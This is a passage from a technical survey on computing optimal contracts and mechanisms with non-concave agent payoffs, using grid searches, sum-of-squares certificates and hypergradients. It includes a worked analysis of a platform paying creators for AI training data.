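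Their fallback puts outputs and efforts on a grid. With the target effort fixed, minimising the expected wage is a convex problem in the worker's utility from each output. Solving it takes 230 to 240 milliseconds and is guaranteed to give a global optimum on the grid. The computed wages are erratic at outputs that rarely occur, although both methods reach essentially the same expected wage.

### Putting the actions on a grid

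The method from the third section, which prices each action profile in turn and keeps the best contract, also works approximately for continuous actions if a grid of K points replaces each agent's range. For a target profile x, the constraints are

**uᵢ(m, x) ≥ uᵢ(m, d, x₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every grid action d.**

When payoffs are linear in payments, as they are for risk-neutral agents, this is a linear program. For the supplier with two efficient outputs, a grid from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.01 gives 401 programs, each with one unknown price and 400 constraints. The best has an output of 3 and a price of 1, for a revenue of 3, as in the first section.

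An agent might still gain by choosing an action between grid points. If his payoff changes by at most L per unit of action and the grid width is h, a grid point within h/2 of his best action gives him at most Lh/2 less. The slope of the supplier's payoff is at most 25 for prices between 0 and 2, so the bound is 25 × 0.005 = 0.125. The bound is tighter for a smooth payoff, because the slope is zero at any peak inside the range. If the second derivative is at most C in absolute value, the loss is at most Ch²/8. For the supplier, C is 44 and the loss is at most 0.0006.

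The true optimum may lie off the grid, so the programs must allow a small violation of their constraints to guarantee that a nearby grid profile remains feasible. With n agents, rounding everyone's action to the grid changes agent i's payoff both when he complies and when he deviates, so the tolerance has to be (2n − 1)Lh/2, where L bounds how fast his payoff changes with any one agent's action. After also accounting for deviations between grid points, the result is an ε-equilibrium with ε = nLh. Since L grows with the size of the payments, the bound also requires a cap on them.

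The number of programs is Kⁿ. With 100 actions per agent and one millisecond per program, the times are:

| Agents | Programs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 10 billion | 116 days |

If the five agents are identical, only the number of agents at each action matters. That leaves about 92 million programs, or roughly a day of computing.

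With one risk-neutral agent, the principal can turn an ε-best response into an exact one with a small loss of revenue. Suppose a contract earns the principal R after payment if the agent complies, and he could gain at most ε by deviating. The principal also gives him a fraction γ of whatever revenue remains after the original payment. He then deviates only if his total payoff does not fall. Deviating raises his original payoff by at most ε, so it can lower his revenue share by at most ε. The principal therefore keeps at least (1 − γ)(R − ε/γ). With R = 0.5, ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.01, that is 0.485. This argument does not extend to several agents, because ε bounds an agent's gain only if the others keep their old actions, and the revenue share may change those actions.

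### Proving that no deviation pays

If the agent's payoff u(m, b) is a polynomial in his action b, a single algebraic identity can replace the infinitely many comparisons between actions. An action x is a best response if the agent earns some amount ρ at x and ρ − u(m, b) is nonnegative for every action b. Writing ρ − u(m, b) as a sum of squares of polynomials proves that it is nonnegative, because squares are never negative.

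The supplier's payoff from output b is (m − 1)b − (b − 1)²(b − 3)². If his slope is zero at x, the price is m = 1 + 4(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), and the identity is

**ρ − u(m, b) = (b − x)²(b + x − 4)² + 2(x − 1)(x − 3)(b − x)².**

If x is at most 1 or at least 3, neither term is ever negative, so x is a best response. If x lies strictly between 1 and 3, the second term is negative and outweighs the first when b is close to 4 − x, so the supplier gains by deviating to such a b. For instance, a supplier at the false peak of 1.05 would gain by moving to 2.95. The principal therefore maximises (2 − m)x subject to x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3, with m given by the formula above, and again finds a revenue of 3 at x = 3.

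Renner and Schmedders (2015), in *A Polynomial Optimization Approach to Principal–Agent Problems*, made this into a general method for payoffs that are polynomials or ratios of polynomials in the agent's action. Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido (2026), in *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent*, set out the formulas. With actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the condition is

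**ρ − u(m, b) = σ₀(b) + σ₁(b)(1 − b²),**

where σ₀ and σ₁ are sums of squares. The second term allows the left-hand side to be negative outside the permitted range. If the payoff has degree d, the identity becomes d + 1 equations between coefficients, plus the requirement that two matrices with about d/2 rows have no negative eigenvalues.

The reformulation is exact for a single action variable, and a solver for polynomial problems can then find the global optimum. It covers, for example, a worker who makes ten independent attempts and whose effort is the probability that each one succeeds, if his cost is also a polynomial. It does not directly cover normally distributed output or Mirrlees's example, because their payoffs contain exponentials.

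Briceño-Arias and colleagues apply the method to two firms that compete to hire one agent. In equilibrium, both offers give him the same expected utility, so each firm's offer sets the other's reservation utility. The algorithms repeatedly solve the one-firm problem to search for the reservation utility at which a firm's maximum profit changes sign.

When an action has several dimensions, a polynomial can be non-negative without being a sum of squares, so Renner (2013), in *Applications of algebraic geometry in economics*, obtains only a relaxation. The same thesis extends the approach to games between several players with non-concave polynomial payoffs and applies it to a model of New Zealand's electricity market with real data. The extension computes equilibria under given rules and does not optimise the rules.

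### One well-chosen rival action

Ke and Ryan show that, for one agent with hidden effort, a single rival action can be enough. Let w be the contract, V(w, a) the principal's expected utility when the agent takes action a, and U(w, a) the agent's. They solve

**max over a, min over â, max over w of V(w, a), subject to U(w, a) ≥ b and U(w, a) ≥ U(w, â).**

In the true problem, one contract must deter every rival action â. Here the principal may tailor the contract to each rival, so the result is an upper bound on the true optimum as long as b does not exceed the agent's utility at an optimum. Ke and Ryan prove that the bound is exact if b equals that utility and higher output is always stronger evidence of higher effort. Their proof relies on the principal and the agent having opposite interests in pay. If the agent's utility is already at b, the principal cannot lower it by tailoring the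 contract.

If the best contract always pays more than the minimum wage, b is the reservation utility. Otherwise, the principal searches for the lowest b at which the agent would choose the computed action.

In one of their examples, output is exponentially distributed with mean a, and the agent chooses a between 0.1 and 0.5. A wage y gives him utility 2√y, effort costs him 1 − (a − 0.5)², his reservation utility is 0 and the minimum wage is 1/16. Effort has zero marginal cost at a = 0.5, so the first-order approach gives a flat wage of 0.25. But under a flat wage the agent picks a = 0.1, where the cost of effort is lowest. The optimal contract uses the rival action â ≈ 0.146 and pays 0.12 for zero output, rising towards 0.32 for high output.

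| Contract | Agent's effort | Expected wage | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, as the first-order approach predicts | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Flat wage, in fact | 0.1 | 0.250 | −0.150 |
| Contract with one rival action | 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.246 |

Under the optimal contract, the agent is indifferent between effort levels 0.5 and 0.146 and does worse with any other effort. The incentive costs the principal only 0.004. A cutting-plane method would first add the constraint for effort 0.1, the best response to the flat wage, and would need further rounds to approach 0.146.

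### Optima where the response jumps

Bai and colleagues use the slope condition only on one side of the jump, as in their repair of Mirrlees's example, and add no deviations. The condition is exact there if, as the principal moves in that direction, there is only one zero-slope action near the desired response and a true best response also stays near it.

Their main theorem then gives optimality conditions with finite multipliers, which the value function alone could not guarantee. But it requires a direction in which the principal's objective is flat at first. Mirrlees's original example has no such direction, because the principal's loss rises at a rate of about 2 as x falls from 1. Bai and colleagues therefore illustrate the theorem with a variant in which the principal chooses two numbers.

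The paper also shows that the exactness result applies to a standard contract model in which effort raises the probability that output comes from a better distribution, and the principal prefers either the lowest or the highest of the agent's best responses. The agent's payoff need not be concave. The paper contains no numerical tests.

### Optima at a kink

Besides allowing too much, the slope condition can exclude the true optimum if a payoff has a kink. Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, gives an example where output is the agent's effort a plus exponentially distributed noise with mean 1. Effort costs a²/2, and the agent's reservation utility is 1.

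A bonus of 1.5 for an output of at least 1 gets the agent to choose a = 1. At that effort he is certain of the bonus, so more effort gains him nothing, while less effort might lose him the bonus. His payoff has a slope of 0.5 just below a = 1 and −1 just above it. The principal earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the most that any contract could achieve. No bonus contract satisfies the zero-slope condition here, so the first-order approach would exclude them all and choose among contracts such as linear ones, the best of which earns 0.464. The zero-slope optimum is therefore no longer an upper bound on revenue. The value-function constraint still works because it uses no derivatives, and the cutting-plane method still works if the slope conditions are left out.

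Jiang's alternative starts from the fact that the principal's profit is expected output, minus the cost of effort, minus the agent's utility u. Only the pair (a, u) matters, so the method first looks for the best pair and then for a contract that delivers it. Any achievable pair with a > 0 must satisfy

**the highest value of fₐ/f over all outputs ≥ c′(a)/(c(a) + u),**

where f is the density of output, fₐ its derivative with respect to effort, and c the cost of effort. The left side is the largest incentive that a unit of expected pay can provide, and c(a) + u is the total expected pay. Jiang proves that if some contract achieves the best pair that satisfies this condition, the contract is optimal.

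In a second example, output is at least a and has density 2a²/x³, so its mean is 2a. Effort costs a³, and the reservation utility is 0. The condition becomes 2/a ≥ 3a²/(a³ + u), or u ≥ a³/2. The principal then maximises 2a − 1.5a³, which gives a = 2/3 and u = 4/27. A bonus of 4/9 for an output of at least 2/3 achieves this pair and gives the principal 8/9, so it is optimal. The agent's payoff under this bonus has a kink at a = 2/3.

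Jiang also derives conditions under which some bonus contract is optimal. These conditions cover every case where the first-order approach correctly finds an optimal bonus contract. The results assume a single risk-neutral agent and nonnegative payments. Jiang gives worked examples but no numerical tests.

### Choosing a method, and what is missing for several agents

| Method | When to choose it | Guarantee covers |
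|---|---|---|
| Value function with a penalty | a global search over each agent's actions is fast | any number of agents |
| Cutting planes | as above, and few deviations matter | any number of agents |
| Action grid | few agents, few action variables, payoffs linear in payments | any number of agents, at a cost of Kⁿ programs |
| Sum of squares | polynomial payoffs | any number of agents, exact if each has one action variable |
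| One rival action | hidden effort, risk-averse agent | one agent |
| Directional first-order approach | analysing an optimum where the response jumps | one agent |
| Implementation relaxation | effort guarantees a minimum output, bonus contracts | one risk-neutral agent |

The guarantees for several agents assume that a solver finds the global optimum of the reformulated problem. That problem is often convex or linear with one agent and a fixed target action, but it is generally neither when the other agents' actions are also variables. The hardness results for teams rule out a fast method that always works.

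One-agent methods can still solve part of the problem. If the principal fixes a target profile and assumes that the other agents comply, finding the cheapest pay for each agent is a separate one-agent problem, as long as no cap links the payments. The fast algorithm of Azevedo and Wolff could solve each of these problems, but the principal would still have to search over the profiles. The results of Ke and Ryan and of Jiang also cover the choice of action, but their proofs do not cover cases where one agent's best action depends on another's.

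All these reformulations are optimistic, since they accept a mechanism if at least one of its equilibria earns the stated revenue. For example, in the contest at r = 1.5, the "spend nothing" deviation does not rule out the worse equilibrium with two active contestants.

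## Searching over the mechanism and testing for deviations

A grid over the agents' actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which limits it to small games. A grid over the mechanism avoids this growth if the principal can quickly compute the agents' response at each grid point. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, solve a problem of this kind with non-concave payoffs and prove that their solution is close to optimal.

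### A platform that pays for training data

A platform hosts n creators and also offers content from its own generative AI, which it trains on the work that creators agree to share. Creator i chooses the quality xᵢ of her work, at a cost cᵢ(xᵢ), and the fraction sᵢ of it that she shares. If X is the total quality of all creators' work, the platform attracts traffic

**T = μX^γ,**

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 0 means that the audience has a fixed size. The AI competes for this traffic with strength

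**Q = α × the sum over all creators j of sⱼxⱼ,**

where the data efficiency α measures how well the AI turns shared work into content that people want. Creator i attracts a fraction xᵢ/(X + Q) of the traffic and the AI attracts Q/(X + Q). Each unit of traffic earns 1. The platform pays a fraction ρ of the AI's earnings to the creators, in proportion to the quality each has shared, and keeps the rest. The mechanism is therefore a single number, ρ. Creator i's payoff is

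**T × xᵢ(1 + αρsᵢ)/(X + Q) − cᵢ(xᵢ).**

Sharing brings in a payment but also strengthens a competitor. Let τᵢ be the fraction of the traffic that creator i would attract if she withheld all her work:

**τᵢ = xᵢ/(X + α × the sum over j ≠ i of sⱼxⱼ).**

Suppose her shared work then draws a fraction f of the traffic to the AI. The AI takes it from everyone in proportion to the traffic they had, so she loses τᵢf and receives ρf. At a given quality, she therefore shares everything if ρ > τᵢ and nothing if ρ < τᵢ. If the two are equal, she is indifferent to how much she shares.

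The platform in the paper wants a *full-sharing equilibrium*, in which every creator shares everything and none can gain by changing her quality, her sharing or both. At ρ = 0 no such equilibrium exists, because sharing only helps the competitor. At ρ = 1 full sharing is the only equilibrium, but the platform keeps nothing.

### Solving the game with sharing enforced

Keinan and Ben-Porat first study an auxiliary game in which creators must share everything and choose only their quality. Creator i's payoff is then

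**K × X^(γ−1) × xᵢ − cᵢ(xᵢ), with K = μ(1 + αρ)/(1 + α).**

With strictly convex costs, this payoff is concave in xᵢ, so the slope conditions are enough to find best responses. The game also has exactly one equilibrium for each ρ. The proof shows that the game is *strictly monotone*. Let vᵢ(x) be the slope of creator i's payoff in her own quality. For any two different profiles x and x′,

**the sum over i of (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) × (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) < 0.**

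The first bit of quality costs almost nothing, so no creator chooses zero quality, and every creator's slope is therefore zero at an equilibrium. If x and x′ were two different equilibria, the sum would be zero, which contradicts the inequality. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, had already proved uniqueness this way for a contest between creators and an AI that learns from all their work, where creators have no say over sharing.

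The auxiliary game has a single equilibrium, x(ρ). Any full-sharing equilibrium at ρ must have the qualities x(ρ), since otherwise some creator could gain by changing only her quality. The platform therefore has only one candidate to test at each ρ, whatever the number of creators.

### Two creators who may withhold

Suppose there are two creators, traffic is fixed at 1, α = 1 and producing quality x costs x²/2. In the auxiliary game, each creator chooses a quality of √((1 + ρ)/8) and earns 3(1 + ρ)/16. The AI attracts half the traffic, so the platform keeps (1 − ρ)/2.

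A creator who withheld at this quality would attract x/(x + 2x) = 1/3 of the traffic. Checking the sharing decision alone therefore suggests ρ = 1/3. Each creator would choose a quality of 0.41 and earn 0.250, and the platform would earn 0.333. Neither creator would gain by changing her quality while sharing or by withholding at the same quality.

She does gain if she both raises her quality to 0.48 and withholds. She then attracts 37.2% of the traffic and earns 0.255 after a quality cost of 0.117. The threshold τᵢ rises with her own quality, so a creator who is indifferent about sharing at 0.41 strictly prefers to withhold at any higher quality.

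The joint choice is non-concave because her payoff is the higher of two curves, one for sharing and one for withholding. Each curve has its own peak. At ρ = 0.352, if the other creator shares, the payoffs are:

| Her quality | Payoff if she shares | Payoff if she withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.411 | 0.2535 | 0.2488 |
| 0.447 | 0.2523 | 0.2523 |
| 0.483 | 0.2486 | 0.2534 |

The peak for sharing is now just above the peak for withholding. The two peaks are equal at ρ ≈ 0.3517, the smallest ρ that supports full sharing, and the platform's best revenue is about 0.324. The naive calculation overstated this revenue by 3%.

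Keinan and Ben-Porat also give a condition that guarantees full sharing is an equilibrium. It requires ρ to exceed τᵢ even at the highest quality a creator could ever afford, which is √2 in the example. There, ρ must be above 0.612, which leaves the platform only 0.194. The required ρ falls as the number of creators grows, because each one then attracts a smaller fraction of the traffic. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that when creators' costs follow a common power of quality, any ρ above zero supports full sharing once there are enough creators.

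### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a grid spacing δ and a tolerance η:

1. Take the next value of ρ on a grid from 0 to 1 with spacing δ.
2. Compute qualities within distance δ of the auxiliary equilibrium x(ρ).
3. For each creator, search for the best quality she could choose if she withheld, with everyone else's behaviour unchanged. Reject ρ if any creator gains more than η.
4. Otherwise compute the platform's revenue, and keep ρ if it beats the best so far.

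Step 3 takes little computation because the auxiliary equilibrium already rules out, up to a small error, any deviation that changes only quality, and partial sharing never does better than both full sharing and full withholding. This leaves one search for each creator over a single number, quality. The search uses a grid that runs up to the quality at which cost exceeds any possible income. Relying on the slope condition could miss the best quality, because when traffic grows in proportion to quality, the income from withholding is convex in quality and the payoff may have several peaks.

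In the example, the steps near the optimum give these results:

| ρ | Payoff if she shares | Best payoff if she withholds | Gain from deviating | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.2494 | 0.2553 | 0.0060 | 0.335 |
| 0.34 | 0.2513 | 0.2545 | 0.0032 | 0.330 |
| 0.35 | 0.2531 | 0.2536 | 0.0005 | 0.325 |
| 0.36 | 0.2550 | 0.2527 | none | 0.320 |

With η = 0.0025 the algorithm returns ρ = 0.35, and with no tolerance it returns 0.36. The tolerance matters for the proof because the values of ρ that support full sharing could in principle all lie between two grid points, and an exact test would then reject every grid point near the optimum.

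### Why a nearby grid point is good enough

The proof relies on every quantity in the problem changing gradually with ρ. In the example, when ρ rises by 0.01, each creator's quality changes by at most 0.0018, the gain from withholding by at most 0.0031 and the platform's revenue by 0.005. A function whose rate of change is bounded in this way is *Lipschitz continuous*.

In general, Keinan and Ben-Porat assume that costs are strongly convex, meaning that the marginal cost of quality rises at no less than some fixed rate b. The equilibrium x(ρ) usually has no formula, but they differentiate the slope conditions and find that it moves at a rate of at most a constant divided by b. They also bound how fast the largest gain from deviating and the platform's revenue change. The argument then runs as follows for a target accuracy ε, with η = ε/4:

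1. Take a ρ* that supports full sharing and earns within ε/2 of the best possible revenue. (The best may be a limit that no ρ attains.)
2. Some grid point ρ lies within δ of ρ*, so x(ρ) is close to x(ρ*), and the computed qualities are close to both.
3. At ρ* nobody gains by deviating. At the grid point, with the computed qualities, nobody gains more than ε/4, so the grid point passes the test.
4. Revenue there is at most a further ε/4 lower, so the algorithm finds a candidate within 3ε/4 of the best.
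5. Replacing the computed qualities with the exact x(ρ) costs at most another ε/4.

The returned ρ therefore earns at least the best revenue minus ε if creators play x(ρ) and share everything. The search in step 3 of the algorithm also introduces some error, which the proof keeps small enough that no creator can gain more than ε by deviating.

With δ = ε/A, the theorem gives a running time of order A²B/ε², where A and B depend on the problem but not on ε. With power costs and n creators, A grows no faster than n² and B no faster than n, so the running time is at most of order n⁵/ε². This is polynomial in n, although doubling the number of creators may multiply the time by 32.

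One step of the running-time proof needs repair. Keinan and Ben-Porat compute x(ρ) by gradient steps and cite a convergence rate of 1/t after t rounds. The theorem they rely on, from *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018), gives this rate for the squared distance to equilibrium. Reaching a distance of δ therefore takes about 1/δ² rounds rather than 1/δ, which raises the total to order 1/ε³. If marginal payoffs change at a bounded rate, a gradient method with a fixed step size would restore the stated bound, because it converges geometrically in a strongly monotone game.

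The constant A is also far too large to use in practice. For the two creators, A is about 40 million even when the formula uses the true range of equilibrium qualities, so ε = 0.01 would require about four billion grid points. The rates of change given above show that 125 are enough. The paper's general lower bound on quality is zero when traffic is fixed, which would make A infinite, but its separate bounds for power costs cover this case. The theorem shows how the work grows, but a platform would choose its grid in another way.

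The platform can, for example, check its result against an upper bound. In a full-sharing equilibrium, nobody gains by withholding if quality stays unchanged, which is simple to test. The best revenue among all ρ that pass this test is therefore at least as high as the true optimum, and in the example it is 0.333. A platform that earns 0.320 at ρ = 0.36 knows, without computing A, that it has at least 96% of the optimum.

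### A shortcut for power costs

Much of the search is unnecessary if creator i's cost is aᵢxᵢ^θ with a common exponent θ above 1, the form that Keinan and Ben-Porat use in their simulations. Multiplying all qualities by the same number then leaves the slope conditions balanced, apart from a factor that ρ can supply. Raising ρ from zero therefore multiplies every creator's equilibrium quality by

**(1 + αρ)^(1/(θ−γ)).**

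Three things follow. First, the platform needs to solve the auxiliary game only once and can rescale the solution for every other ρ. Second, a higher ρ raises each creator's payoff from sharing and lowers her payoff from withholding, because the others and the AI they train become stronger competitors. The values of ρ that support full sharing therefore run from some minimum up to 1, and repeated halving finds that minimum quickly. Third, revenue is proportional to

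**(1 − ρ)(1 + αρ)^(γ/(θ−γ)),**

which has a single peak at

**ρ = γ/θ − (θ − γ)/(αθ)**

if this is positive, and otherwise falls throughout. The best ρ is the larger of the peak and the minimum.

Keinan and Ben-Porat propose the peak formula for platforms that are too large for the algorithm. They prove that, with enough creators and traffic, the formula earns at least a fraction (2α + 2)^(−γ/(θ−γ)) of the optimum. With α = 5, γ = 0.8 and θ = 1.5, the formula gives ρ = 0.44 and is guaranteed only 6% of the optimum. But by the scaling argument, it is exactly optimal whenever it supports full sharing.

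### What the simulations found

In the simulations, 20 creators have costs aᵢx^1.5, with each aᵢ drawn at random between 1 and 10. The other default settings are μ = 100, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. Keinan and Ben-Porat then vary one setting at a time, with 150 random draws for each. They try 100 values of ρ, solve the slope conditions with a standard root-finder, and accept a value if no creator gains more than 0.0001 by withholding. The experiments took about six hours in total on a laptop.

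The smallest ρ that supports full sharing falls as the number of creators grows and as the AI becomes more efficient. The optimal ρ, however, is higher for a more efficient AI, and it levels off when there are many creators. The peak formula explains both findings. With α = 0.5 the peak is below zero, so the platform pays the minimum, and the curves for the minimum and the optimum are almost identical in the results. With a more efficient AI, the peak, which does not depend on the number of creators, lies above the minimum once there are enough of them. The platform then pays more than it has to because higher quality brings in more traffic.

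At the platform's optimum, the platform earns more when there are more creators, but the average creator earns less. A weak AI is worse for the platform and better for the creators than a strong one.

Keinan and Ben-Porat also find a higher minimum at μ = 100 than at μ = 50 and infer that creators ask for more when traffic grows, but this does not follow from the model. With power costs, changing μ multiplies all equilibrium qualities by one factor and all payoffs, including those from deviations, by another, so the exact minimum does not change. The difference must come from the numerical procedure or the random draws.

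### When the recipe carries over

The method fixes the part of each agent's behaviour that makes payoffs non-concave, solves the concave game that remains, and then tests whether any agent can gain by deviating in both parts together. It requires that this auxiliary game have a single equilibrium that moves smoothly with the mechanism, that the test for deviations be fast, and that the mechanism have few parameters.

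The first condition also holds in other settings. *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026) assumes a unique equilibrium that changes at a bounded rate, and lists quantity competition between firms, traffic routing and security games among the problems where uniqueness is common. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) proves that the loads in a congestion game change at a bounded rate, under conditions that allow kinks where players start or stop using a road. A grid search can handle these kinks because it needs no derivatives, but it can fail if the response jumps or changes extremely fast. Extremely fast changes are how a single number could encode a hard logical puzzle in the linear bilevel problems discussed earlier.

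The equilibrium may not be unique if the AI has diminishing returns to data. Keinan and Ben-Porat consider an AI whose strength is α(s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ)^β for some β below 1. This makes the auxiliary game non-concave, and in some instances they found several approximate equilibria with different qualities. They still computed results by having creators respond to each other in turn, and the main patterns persisted, but the guarantee no longer applies.

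The deviation test can also require a lot of computation. If creators work on K separate topics and choose whether to share in each, a creator has 2^K − 1 ways to withhold something. With ten topics, the platform needs 1,023 searches per creator, each over ten qualities at once. If a creator's cost of work on one topic does not depend on their work on the others, the platform can test each topic separately.

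The number of mechanism parameters is the tightest limit. Suppose the platform tries 100 values of each parameter, and solving the auxiliary game and testing deviations takes 10 milliseconds:

| Parameters | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 second |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1 million | 3 hours |
| 5 | 10 billion | 3 years |

No choice of test points avoids this growth in the worst case. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) gives the standard argument. If revenue changes at a rate of at most L, any untested region of radius greater than ε/L could hide a peak higher than ε, even if every test so far has returned zero. Ruling this out with d parameters takes about (L/ε)^d tests. Methods that use past results to skip unpromising regions help in low dimensions, but *LIPO+* (Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues, 2024) proves that one well-known family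 of them soon does little better than random guessing as the dimension rises.

A principal with more parameters can give up the guarantee and search locally. In *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025), a local search with five restarts evaluated 100 to 150 different games on average, compared with 300 for the full grid. But the full grid gives the principal the equilibria at every grid point, so they can re-rank the mechanisms under a different selection rule, such as choosing the worst equilibrium, with almost no extra computation.

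### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers revenue at an ε-equilibrium, which can be much higher than revenue at an exact equilibrium. In the example, the algorithm returned ρ = 0.35, where a creator gains 0.0005 by withholding, so full sharing is not an exact equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium is for both creators to withhold everything, which leaves the platform with nothing instead of 0.325. A slightly higher ρ restores the full-sharing equilibrium and lowers revenue by less than 0.001.

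Even then, full sharing may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose creator 2 withholds. Creator 1 would attract half the traffic by withholding too, and at ρ = 0.352 that is worth more than the platform's payment. If neither shares, each chooses a quality of 0.5 and earns 0.375. The best a creator can do by switching to sharing is to lower her quality to 0.4 and earn 0.336. The pure equilibria of the example are:

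| ρ | Who shares in equilibrium | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.352 | nobody | 0 |
| 0.352 to 0.478 | both, or nobody | 0.324 to 0.261, or 0 |
| above 0.478 | both | below 0.261 |

The optimistic optimum is thus 0.324, and a platform that wants full sharing as the only outcome gets just under 0.261. Communication among the workers in the two-worker example made the good equilibrium more likely, but here it would hurt the platform. Both creators earn 0.375 if neither shares and about 0.254 if both do, so creators who can talk to each other have good reason to agree to withhold. For this reason, *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) adopts the pessimistic rule. Above 0.478, withholding is no longer stable, and the creators are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each shares although both would earn more if neither did.

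The algorithm also considers only equilibria in which everyone shares everything. When creators differ greatly in size, the platform might earn more by letting a large creator withhold than by raising ρ for everyone to get her to share everything. Keinan and Ben-Porat leave this open.

They show that the rule for dividing the money matters as much as the amount. Full sharing can fail to be an equilibrium even if the platform pays out all of the AI's earnings, splitting them equally among creators who share everything. In their example, two creators have costs of 0.1x² and 0.4x², with α = γ = 1 and μ = 10. The lower-cost creator chooses a quality of 37.5 and earns 164 if she shares, but 172 if she withholds at the same quality. Paying everything to the creator who contributes most also fails, because the others then strengthen the AI without being paid. A search over ρ under either rule might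 therefore find no value that supports full sharing, whereas the proportional rule always supports it at ρ = 1.

A one-parameter model may also leave out decisions that respond to the mechanism. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sets prices for creators' content and for AI content, and two creators of different quality who decide whether to stay. If the platform does not pay for training data, it has to keep creators' content cheap enough for the weaker creator to sell some, because she would otherwise leave and take her data. If it must pay, her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her, and the platform raises the price of creators' content until she sells nothing. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases. Both creators earn more with payment, but consumers are worse off, and the weaker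 creator only supplies training data. The platform in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model sets no prices, so a search over ρ cannot detect this effect.

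## Following the gradient through the equilibrium

Searching a grid of mechanisms works for one or two parameters, but an auction whose rules are a neural network can have hundreds. The principal can instead start from a reasonable mechanism, compute how a small change in each parameter would affect revenue, take a small step in the direction that increases revenue fastest, and repeat. Changing a parameter affects revenue both directly and by shifting the agents' equilibrium. The derivative that includes both effects is the *hypergradient*.

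### Deriving the hypergradient

Write V(m, x) for the list of slopes of the agents' payoffs, each taken in the agent's own action. If payoffs are concave and no agent is at a limit of his range, x is an equilibrium exactly when V(m, x) = 0. When m changes, the equilibrium x(m) has to move so that every slope stays at zero:

**∂V/∂m + J × dx/dm = 0.**

Here J is the *Jacobian*, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which agent j's action changes the slope of agent i's payoff. The *implicit function theorem* guarantees that the equilibrium moves smoothly if J has an inverse. Solving for dx/dm and adding the direct effect gives

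**dR/dm = ∂R/∂m − (∂V/∂m)ᵀ (Jᵀ)⁻¹ ∂R/∂x,**

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.

Each of the two buyers in the pricing game enjoys the good more when the other uses it. If the seller charges both the same price p, the slope of buyer i's payoff is 1 + 0.5xⱼ − p − 2xᵢ. At p = 0.3 each buys 0.467 units, and revenue is 0.28.

- **Direct effect.** The seller collects the price on 0.933 units, so revenue rises at a rate of 0.933 if purchases stay the same.
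- **Effect through the agents.** A higher price lowers both slopes at a rate of 1. To restore them to zero, each purchase has to change at a rate x′ with −1 − 2x′ + 0.5x′ = 0, so x′ = −0.667. Two buyers at 0.3 per unit make this −0.4.
- **Total.** The hypergradient is 0.533.

The seller should therefore raise the price. With steps of 0.3 times the hypergradient, the price goes from 0.3 to 0.46, then to 0.492, and approaches the best common price of 0.5. A seller who looked only at the direct effect would find a positive derivative at every price at which anyone buys, and would keep raising the price until nobody bought.

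The formula's main advantage over a grid is that the computation hardly grows with the number of parameters, because the principal solves one system of equations, Jᵀw = ∂R/∂x, and uses the same w for every parameter.

### Replacing second derivatives with a second game

V contains first derivatives, so J contains second derivatives, one for every pair of action variables. If ten bidders each follow a strategy with 1,000 such variables, J has 100 million entries, and solving the system directly takes several hundred billion operations at every step. Iterative solvers avoid storing J, but they still need products of second derivatives with vectors.

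Ho and colleagues first describe a way round this for games with a symmetric Jacobian, where agent j affects agent i's incentives exactly as much as i affects j's:

1. Solve the game and call the equilibrium x*.
2. Add a small fraction δ of the principal's revenue to every agent's payoff and solve the game again. Call the new equilibrium x^δ.
3. For each agent, compute how much the derivative of his payoff with respect to m changes when he alone moves from x* to x^δ. Add these changes up and divide by δ.

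In the pricing game with δ = 0.01, each buyer in the second game receives an imaginary 1% of the revenue and so buys 0.002 more. The derivative of a buyer's payoff with respect to the price is minus his purchase, so the changes in these derivatives add up to −0.004 across the buyers. Dividing by 0.01 gives −0.4, the effect through the agents. The calculation uses only first derivatives.

### When influence runs one way

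The second game shifts the equilibrium by −J⁻¹ ∂R/∂x per unit of δ, but the hypergradient uses (Jᵀ)⁻¹ in place of J⁻¹. The shortcut therefore works only if J is symmetric, which it generally is not in auctions.

Suppose buyer 2 follows buyer 1 but not the reverse. Buyer 1's payoff is x₁(1 − p₁) − x₁², buyer 2's is x₂(1 + x₁ − p₂) − x₂², and the seller can charge them different prices. At a price of 0.5 for each, the calculation is:

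| | Buyer 1's price | Buyer 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| True effect through the agents | −0.375 | −0.250 |
| True hypergradient | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Uncorrected estimate of the effect through the agents | −0.250 | −0.375 |
| Uncorrected hypergradient | 0 | 0 |

The seller should charge buyer 1 less, because buyer 1's purchases attract buyer 2. The uncorrected estimate reverses the direction of influence, attributing to buyer 2's price an indirect effect that only buyer 1's price has. Gradient steps that use this estimate converge to a price of 0.5 for both buyers, which earns 0.3125, whereas prices of 1/3 for buyer 1 and 2/3 for buyer 2 earn 0.3333. A smaller δ or more computing time would not help.

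Training physical networks by letting them settle into a steady state can produce the same error. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error grows with the asymmetric part of the Jacobian J, and that the estimate points in exactly the wrong direction if J has no symmetric part. The paper corrects the error by adding a term that turns J into Jᵀ in the second system, which requires knowing the asymmetric part.

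Ho and colleagues correct the error with first derivatives alone. They define

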